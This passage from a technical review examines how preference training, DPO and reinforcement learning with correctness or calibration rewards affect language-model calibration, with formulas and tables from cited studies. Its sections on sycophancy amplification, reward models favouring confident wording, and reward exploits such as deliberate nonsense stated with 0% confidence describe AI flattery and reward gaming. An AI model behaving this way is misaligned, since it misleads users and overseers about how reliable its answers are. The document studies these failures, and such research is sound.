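where a₁ and a₂ are each answer's reward minus the current average reward. In the example above, this comes to 0.4q(1 − q). It is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the preferred answer keeps gaining. Sinha and colleagues describe the growth of the ratio as exponential, but here it slows down as q approaches 1, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about eight times as long as going from 0.6 to 0.9. A developer who stops early would therefore see less overconfidence than the optimum implies.

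Sinha and colleagues attribute the problem to multiplying the learning signal for each answer by the answer's current probability. They propose dividing the reward by that probability. The learner can then settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards, which in the example would be the calibrated values of 0.6 and 0.4. This result follows from their formula, but they developed the method to keep outputs diverse and did not test the result on factual questions.

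### Adding a penalty for leaving the starting model

In practice, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over the new model's answers, where p(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y and π(y) is the new model's. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β × KL divergence

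with β setting the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the optimum. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives r(y) − β(ln(π(y)/p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0, where r(y) is the reward and λ is a constant that is the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

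π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

In the example, the average reward for each answer is its chance of being right, 0.6 or 0.4. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the preferred answer go from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(0.2/0.1), or about 11. A probability of 0.6 becomes about 0.92. Other penalties give these results:

| β | Probability of the preferred answer | Accuracy of sampled answers | Confidence minus accuracy for the preferred answer |
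| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.60 | 52% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 53% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 60% | 0.39 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 60% | 0.40 |

The penalty limits the damage to calibration but doesn't remove its cause. In this example, calibration worsens by five points for each percentage point of accuracy gained, whatever the value of β.

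Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the strength of the evidence, which helps explain the overconfidence. Independent evidence favoring the preferred answer by a factor of 7.4 would justify moving from 0.6 to 0.92. But the reward here only reflects the 60% success rate that the model's probability already expressed, so the update counts the same information twice. If the model can recognize individual questions, however, it can learn from the reward which answer is right in each case, and high confidence is justified. Whether the training hurts calibration therefore depends on how much of the rise in confidence comes from learning answers and how much from becoming more confident in guesses.

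A penalty can also preserve differences in confidence between more and less reliable answers, which pure reward maximization destroys. The hypothetical model from the previous section was calibrated and gave half its answers with 60% confidence and half with 80%. If each question has two candidate answers, training with β = 0.1 raises these confidence levels to 91.7% and 99.94%. The most likely answers don't change, so accuracy stays at 70%, while ECE rises from 0 to about 0.26. The more reliable answers still have higher confidence, so AUROC stays at 0.62 and resolution at 0.01. A correction that maps 91.7% back to 60% and 99.94% back to 80% would restore the original calibration. Without the penalty, both levels would go to 100% and no correction could separate them. Even with the penalty, estimating confidence from 20 samples per question would only partly separate the two groups. All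 20 samples would give the same answer for about 99% of the questions originally answered with 80% confidence, but also for about 18% of those originally answered with 60%.

### A bound on the change in calibration

DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its standard version has the same optimum as reward training with a KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalize it to other measures of distance and call the result f-DPO. They also prove that if two models give similar probabilities, their calibration errors can't differ much. For the KL divergence, the result is

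ECE after training − ECE before training ≤ average over questions of 2√(2 × KL divergence)

So a well-calibrated starting model should remain fairly well calibrated if training hardly changes its probabilities. In the example with β = 1, the divergence is about 0.005 and the bound is 0.19, while ECE actually rises by 0.05. With β = 0.1, the divergence is 0.26 and the bound is 1.44, which is uninformative because ECE can't exceed 1. The KL bound stops being informative once the divergence reaches 1/8 on every question.

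The bound also doesn't hold for ordinary ECE. The proof's measure takes the gap between confidence and the chance of being right on each question, then averages those gaps, whereas ordinary ECE first pools questions with the same confidence. A model that gives each of two options 50% on every question has an ECE of 0, because its sampled answers are right half the time. If the model changes so that it always gives the right option 51% and the wrong one 49%, answers at 51% are always right and answers at 49% are always wrong, so ECE rises to 0.49. The divergence between the two versions is only 0.0002, for which the bound would allow an increase of at most 0.04.

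Wang and colleagues checked the trend on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, by measuring how well its probabilities predicted which of two replies people had preferred. Calibration error grew during training, but less so under stronger penalties, which is consistent with the theorem. Because the test concerns human preferences, it provides little evidence about the model's confidence in facts.

### Must a calibrated model produce falsehoods?

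One theorem seems to put truthfulness and calibration in direct conflict. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal conditions, in which the training documents contain no falsehoods and at most one such fact each, and unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. If there are n documents, then with probability of at least 99%

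rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when there is a lot of data and far more ways to be wrong than right.

The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how often the next document will contain a new fact. If half of all lunch reports in the training data appear only once, about half of future lunch reports will be new. A calibrated model therefore has to give new reports about half of its probability. But it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all possible new reports are false, so about half of the lunch reports it generates will be made up.

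Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be made much tighter. A simple program that generates facts from its training data and random unseen statements in the right proportions would be almost perfectly calibrated, and it would produce falsehoods no more often than the share of facts that appear once in that data. The theorem doesn't apply to everything that models get wrong. References to books usually appear many times in the training data, and arithmetic follows rules, so errors about either aren't statistically necessary.

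Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions. Their proof recasts generation as a test of telling true statements from false ones. Half the statements in the test are true and drawn from real text, and half are random falsehoods. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of possible falsehoods. Its error rate is the average of the share of falsehoods it accepts and the share of true statements it rejects.

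- Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/N, so the share of falsehoods accepted is no more than the total probability the model gives them.
- The share of true text rejected is at most the model's total probability for rejected statements plus δ, the calibration gap at the cutoff. That total consists of the rejected falsehoods and at most 1/N for each true statement.

Adding these together gives

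rate of falsehoods ≥ 2 × test error − (number of true statements / N) − δ

For a birthday absent from the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that gives all 365 dates equal probability rejects every date, so its test error is 1/2, and δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 = 0.997, almost exactly the rate at which the model gives a wrong date.

In both results, calibration is a property of generated text. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. This differs from calibration in the sense that a model's confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. They reprint a chart in which GPT-4's calibration worsens after reinforcement learning and say their theoretical model suggests this change, but they note that the chart measures calibration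 on a multiple-choice test, not the kind they study. The chart is therefore only loosely related to the theorem.

The conflict largely disappears when calibration is measured on the answers a model gives. A model that guesses a birthday at random with a confidence of 1/365 is nearly always wrong, yet perfectly calibrated. Declining to answer would also avoid the falsehood. If a model knows 80 of 100 birthdays, gives those 80 with full confidence and says "I don't know" to the rest, it states no falsehoods and its confidence is right every time it answers. It is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense, because it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and declines every other question.

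### When to answer and when to abstain

Whether a model learns to abstain depends on how developers score it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs c points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c, which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). To make the break-even point equal to a chosen threshold t, set c = t/(1 − t). The expected score of answering is then

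p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. An error should cost 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, but by their own formula that cost corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case t = 0. Wrong answers lose no points, so a model scores best by always guessing, however small its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that this scoring keeps rewarding models for confident guesses, and that a few extra hallucination tests won't outweigh it. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions. A single model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, a behavior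 they call behavioral calibration.

A model trained at one fixed threshold, such as t = 0.75, only has to distinguish answers with more than a 75% chance of being right from those with less, which doesn't require calibration in the usual sense. If an answer is right 80% of the time, expected reward is highest when the model always gives it, so its token probability still goes to 1. Abstention therefore makes the model more truthful without correcting its confidence in the answers it does give.

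Varying the threshold asks for more, because averaging over all thresholds leads to the Brier score, as it did for the population of users in the previous section. With the scores multiplied by 1 − t and t spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t earns on average

½ × (y − (q − y)²)

where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is half of a reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty, the same kind of combined reward that Damani and colleagues use in their training experiments. Behavioral calibration over all thresholds is therefore closely related to ordinary calibration.

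### How far the optimum describes a trained model

The formulas for reward training describe the best possible model for a given objective. Real training runs for a limited number of steps on a limited set of questions, and it changes weights that affect all of a model's behavior. The theory can't predict how far a particular model will move from 0.6 toward 0.92, or what will happen on questions unlike those in its training data.

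It also explains surprisingly little about stated confidence. If the reward depends only on the answer, a percentage that the model writes afterward doesn't affect the reward. The formula with the KL penalty then multiplies the probability of every percentage that could follow a given chain of reasoning and answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. At the optimum, stated confidence could rise only because the model reasons differently or gives different answers. Without a penalty, the reward doesn't determine the percentage at all. Yet the model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers stated high confidence on everything. The incentive to guess can't directly cause this. The high confidence may be a side effect of how training changed the model's reasoning or its shared weights, and we would need experiments to find out.

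## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration. On part of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer letters A, B, C and D with how often each letter was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. This method counts all four options, which makes overconfidence look smaller than counting only the chosen one. If a model overstates the probability of its chosen option by 15 percentage points, it must understate the other three by 15 points in total, so the average error per option is 7.5 points.

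Post-training with RLHF also made GPT-4 much more truthful on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, where the base version had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5. The two versions of GPT-4 were about equally accurate on multiple-choice exams. OpenAI gave no calibration figures for TruthfulQA, so GPT-4's calibration could have improved on those questions and worsened on the exams.

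### Temperature and stated confidence as repairs

Kadavath and colleagues had already found poor calibration in models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. They largely fixed it on three evaluations with temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by a number, T, before converting them to probabilities. They used T = 2.5 for all three, which on a question with two options turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. They warned, though, that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that temperature scaling couldn't fix.

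A single temperature can restore calibration only if training sharpened all of a model's probabilities by about the same factor, and later work found that it often hadn't. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, got better results by predicting a separate temperature for each token. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fitted one temperature to each of four preference-trained models. This reduced ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11 but left some miscalibration.

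In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence as a number. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA. Most of these models didn't expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from agreement among ten sampled answers. When the models gave a single answer with a percentage, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the sampled estimate in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the sampled estimate. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often lowered ECE further, and cut ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.065.

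Stated confidence was still far from calibrated on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.350 with a single guess. A lower ECE also didn't always make the confidence more useful. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, switching to stated confidence cut ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but the Brier score after temperature scaling worsened from 0.156 to 0.186. The comparison may also slightly disadvantage the sampled estimate, because ten identical answers give an estimate of 100%, which temperature scaling can't lower. However, doubling the number of samples made little difference for ChatGPT.

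### Six open models, with and without the chat format

Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format that marks the user's and the model's turns, while base models receive plain text. Earlier comparisons changed the training and the format together, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated them. They tested six open models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU in three setups: the base model, the instruction-tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned model in its chat format.

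Instruction tuning, which here covers all of a model's post-training, raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1. The chat format added another 1.1 points to accuracy and 2.7 to ECE. Training therefore accounted for about five sixths of the total rise in ECE. The averages hide large differences between models, as the largest and one of the smallest show:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | ECE of stated percentage |
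| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 78.6% | 0.080 | 0.141 | 0.214 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.143 | 0.414 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 0.456 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 | 0.713 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 | 0.713 |

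In the chat format, Gemma's ECE, Brier score and error rate are all about 0.42, a sign that it assigned nearly 100% probability to whichever option it chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but that would give such a model an ECE and Brier score of about 0.21, so the token-probability figures appear to cover only the chosen option. Llama's Brier score rose much less than Gemma's, from 0.123 to 0.143. The Brier skill score, which adjusts for accuracy, fell from about 0.36 to 0.13 for Llama and from 0.21 to −0.71 for Gemma. In all three model families, ECE rose at least about twice as much in the smaller model as in the larger one.

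The instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated than the base models when asked for their confidence. The researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, using P(True), a percentage, and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Between the base models and the instruction-tuned models in chat format, average ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True), from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages, and from 0.34 to 0.50 for the verbal scale. In the chat format, the percentages were much worse calibrated than the token probabilities.

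The two studies measured confidence in different sets of answers, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Tian and colleagues asked how sure a model was of the answer it had just chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, only one of which was right. A model that states 85% confidence in every answer, and gets 85% of its own answers right, would look perfectly calibrated on the first test. On the second, its ECE would be 0.60, because only 25% of the options are right.

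The researchers then kept each answer the same and changed only whether it appeared in the user's turn or the model's. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with the verbal scale. ECE was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The pattern held on math problems, TruthfulQA and open-ended questions, and in a test of GPT-5.2, ECE was 8 to 11 points higher. A tendency to flatter the user would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias" and suggest a simple remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right.

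Some of the improvement from that remedy was to be expected. Three quarters of the options were wrong and the models overrated them, so almost any change that lowered the models' confidence would have lowered ECE. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether the remedy also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Near-certain errors on open-ended questions

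On MMLU, post-training improved accuracy somewhat but worsened calibration. Huang and colleagues found that both got worse when they compared five pairs of models on 22,267 open-ended questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure people and works. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair, and ECE rose from at most 0.10 to between 0.26 and 0.40. For Mistral Nemo 12B, ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264. The 10-point drop in accuracy can account for at most about 0.10 of that rise, so the model must also have become more confident.

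Their main result is that errors with a token probability of 95% or more became 10 to 35 times as common. Much of this increase comes from the models giving more answers, right or wrong, with that much confidence. Mistral Nemo gave 1,746 such answers before post-training and 5,326 after it, and the share that were wrong rose from 3% to 11%. The number of confident answers and their error rate each roughly tripled, so confident errors rose about tenfold.

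Huang and colleagues also removed the chat format, and concluded that the changed weights were responsible for most of the near-certain errors. Their counts don't really support this:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

For Llama, adding the chat format produced 529 of the 619 extra errors, and for Qwen3 it produced 546 of 832. Mistral was the only model for which the changed weights produced about half of the extra errors. The format evidently matters much more for near-certain errors in free-form answers than for average ECE on multiple-choice questions.

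### Reward models that favor confident wording

RLHF usually trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) suspected that reward models favor high stated confidence regardless of a response's quality. To test this, they took pairs of responses with the better one labeled and added a line such as "Confidence: 9", using 7 to 10 as high scores and 0 to 3 as low scores. When a reward model rated the same response with a high score and with a low one, it consistently rated the high-score version higher, even for the worse response of a pair.

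*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related bias in ordinary wording. An open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored statements that didn't mention certainty highest, at 4.0 on average, followed by statements with strengthening words at 0.8 and hedged statements at −1.9. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for dropping hedges whether or not its answers are right.

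But training doesn't necessarily pass on a reward model's bias. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured its stated confidence on six datasets with two kinds of prompt. They say ordinary PPO degrades calibration, but Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 when the model reasoned step by step, but only because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while stated confidence stayed close to 100%.

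Ordinary PPO also wasn't a direct test, because none of its training prompts asked for a confidence score. In another run, the researchers added such requests to some prompts and kept the biased reward model. When the resulting model answered without reasoning first, ECE was higher than before PPO on five of the six datasets. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 41% to 44% while ECE rose from 0.46 to 0.55. This result is good evidence for the mechanism and one of the few cases where a preference-trained model became more accurate and worse calibrated on the same questions about misconceptions.

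Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating 90% adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores one point below, the same 90% subtracts 0.8.

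On CommonsenseQA, without reasoning, ordinary PPO gave Llama an ECE of 0.173. The first remedy lowered it to 0.121 and the second to 0.046, with accuracy around 77%. AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, so the model's confidence became more realistic on average but hardly better at identifying errors. This may be partly because the formula's adjustment is linear in s, so a model gets the most reward by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. Scoring confidence by its distance from the outcome has the same flaw, which a proper scoring rule would avoid.

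Preference training doesn't always make a model's wording less faithful to its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* tested two publicly released intermediate versions of Tulu 3 8B, one trained on example responses and the other trained further with DPO. Without special prompting, both had an average faithfulness score of 0.40.

### Preference training that concentrates probability

Xiao and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't depend on a preference for confident wording. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that matched human opinion would split its probability between them 70 to 30. But if the pair appears once in the training data, with one winner, the data don't record the 30% who disagreed, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. Xiao and colleagues call the result preference collapse and argue that it carries over to multiple-choice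 questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

Xiao and colleagues measured ECE in four models trained with RLHF or DPO, then fine-tuned each with the log loss on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with the Tulu recipe, ECE on similar questions fell from 0.195 to 0.024, while accuracy rose from 62% to 64%. ECE in the other three fell to between 0.04 and 0.07. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training data, the Tulu model's ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.069, but temperature scaling lowered it about as much, to 0.068.

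This is a useful remedy but weak evidence for the proposed cause, because training on labeled answers with the log loss should make letter probabilities more realistic whatever made them unrealistic. The choice of models also limits what we can conclude from the study about preference training in general. Xiao and colleagues deliberately picked poorly calibrated models and left out Meta's own release of Llama 3.1 8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for that model's instruction-tuned version in chat format, and *DiCal* (2026) also found significant overconfidence in post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

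A second version of the fine-tuning also trained the model on the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. The Tulu model's accuracy rose to 83% on similar questions, but its ECE was 0.090. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration that begins once accuracy passes some threshold. Such a trade-off isn't inevitable, because a model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer always has an ordinary ECE of zero, but it may still be a practical problem for this kind of training. On ARC-Challenge, both versions got 80% right, so the second version's extra accuracy didn't carry over to new questions.

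### How much of this is due to truthfulness?

RLHF rewards what people like, and people sometimes like false statements. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. They prove that an ideal learner with a KL penalty will agree more often after training exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses have a higher average reward, exponentially weighted, than its other responses. For example, suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 40% of its responses, and agreeing earns a reward higher by β, the strength of the penalty. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, which raises the rate to 64%. If corrections earn the higher reward, the same training makes the model more truthful. Because preference training can make a model more or less truthful, a loss of calibration after it isn't necessarily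 caused by greater truthfulness.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model toward falsehood also damages its calibration. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Despite the paper's title, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, an increase that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Accuracy fell slightly, from 55.6% to 54.9%.

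That result doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless. The 95% intervals for the two ECE values were each about 0.05 wide, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The training lasted only 750 steps, and Sahoo notes that the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training. Sahoo also measured letter probabilities on ordinary questions, which contained no user mistake to agree with, but a model might become overconfident mainly when a user suggests an answer.

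A rise in ECE between a base model and its released final version could come from any of several training steps. Developers typically train on example responses, on preferences and on rewards for correct answers (RLVR), using different data for each. Huang and colleagues followed one Llama 3.1 8B lineage through the stages and concluded that training on example responses made the model's choices less spread out, while preference training widened the lead of the model's favored option. But the stages differed in their data as well as their objectives.

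Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B on the same material from seven tasks. They trained one on example responses with the log loss, one with DPO and one with a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. Training with the log loss cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. This supports the theoretical argument that the training objective affects calibration. However, the material included questions about whether an answer was correct, so the log loss could directly teach one of the confidence signals that the researchers then tested.

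*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training on general instruction data with the log loss can damage calibration on a multilingual version of MMLU before any preference training. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability for each correct token slightly below 100%, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset with little loss of accuracy. Some of the overconfidence in released models may therefore come from learning to imitate example responses, which involves neither human preferences nor a reward for truth.

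## Experiments that reward correct answers

Preference training rewards answers that people like, which are not always true. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards correctness more directly, using a program that compares each answer with a known correct one. This makes it a cleaner test of whether training a model to give true answers damages its calibration.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information. One copy trained with RLVR. The other also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q, and earned

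reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty, and the researchers call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Neither run had a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| | Base | RLVR | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
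| HotpotQA Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other datasets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

RLVR lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose, and the model's stated confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. RLCR's accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than RLVR's, and its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on the same questions.

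Most of RLCR's improvement came from lowering average confidence to the right level. A model that stated 62% confidence on every HotpotQA question would have had a Brier score of about 0.235, and RLCR's score of 0.21 is only modestly better. The RLCR model can tell right answers from wrong ones only to a limited extent.

The comparison may be flawed because the RLVR model never practiced stating a confidence. The researchers instead added a sentence after its answer that prompted it for a percentage. To check whether this explained the gap, they gave it the RLCR model's instructions to analyze its uncertainty, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Both changes are small compared with the gap between the models, so the reward explains most of the difference.

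RLVR also did less damage to token probabilities than to stated confidence. The average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, about as bad as its stated confidence, but an AUROC of 0.72. The probabilities were far too high, but they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so rescaling might make them useful.

### Why the combined reward works

Damani and colleagues prove that, when the calibration penalty is the Brier score, a model can't increase its expected reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Without this proof, it isn't obvious that adding a calibration penalty is safe, because such an answer avoids the penalty.

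Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is correct, p. That reward is p², which increases with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For example, if one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance, stating those chances gives expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.16. Giving the more likely answer with 100% confidence gives only 0.20.

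With the log score in place of the Brier score, a calibrated answer earns on average

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less than deliberate nonsense. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 point to 5 limits the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance, but no finite reward removes it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. The Brier version also needs a large enough reward for correctness. If a right answer earned only half a point, any answer with less than a 50% chance would earn less than nonsense.

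Because of the p² formula, RLCR also gives a model less incentive than RLVR to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong, which could slow its learning on hard material. Raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.02 under RLCR. Raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.10 under RLVR and 0.18 under RLCR.

The combined reward also does not calibrate the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. A model gets the highest reward by always giving its best answer and stating its doubt in words. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a test of medical diagnosis. Of three diagnoses sampled per patient from single-answer models, an average of 62% were distinct after RLVR but only 50% after RLCR. Estimating the RLCR model's confidence from agreement among samples would still give too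 high a figure.

Puri and colleagues propose having the model list several answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. Models trained this way found more of the plausible diagnoses, but their first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer RLCR model.

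### The same rewards in mathematics

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 math problems with checkable answers from the Big-Math collection. On three sets of math problems, RLVR raised accuracy from 56.1% to 72.9% and RLCR to 72.7%. ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26 with RLVR and to 0.10 with RLCR. The RLVR model's AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while RLCR's was 0.67.

On five datasets outside mathematics, RLVR raised ECE from 0.45 to 0.49 even though accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.5%. Higher accuracy alone should have lowered the ECE of an overconfident model, so the model's average confidence must have risen more than its accuracy. RLCR lowered ECE on these datasets to 0.25.

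The uncertainty analyses that RLCR produced for math problems were rather generic. To improve them, the researchers first trained the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and then applied RLCR. This raised AUROC on math to 0.78 and lowered ECE to 0.08. Outside math, ECE fell to 0.18, the lowest of any version, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%, below the base model. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the model forget some of what it knew.

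### Three training methods on the same material

RLVR and RLCR are both forms of reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3 4B on the same material, one with the log loss, one with direct preference optimization (DPO) and one with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen label on multiple-choice tasks, and of "Yes" on the other tasks, where they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

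| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Log loss | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell with both GRPO and DPO, but AUROC fell only with DPO. Their claim that both methods degrade the reliability of confidence is stronger than these results support.

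They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. This fits the averages for GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8. But it doesn't fit TriviaQA without supporting text, where GRPO left accuracy at about 54% while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. The self-assessment questions in the training material may explain the improvement, since GRPO rewarded correct answers to those too.

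The experiment also can't show how GRPO affects a calibrated model, because the starting model was already overconfident and Alibaba had already trained it with GRPO. The results only show how further training affects such a model.

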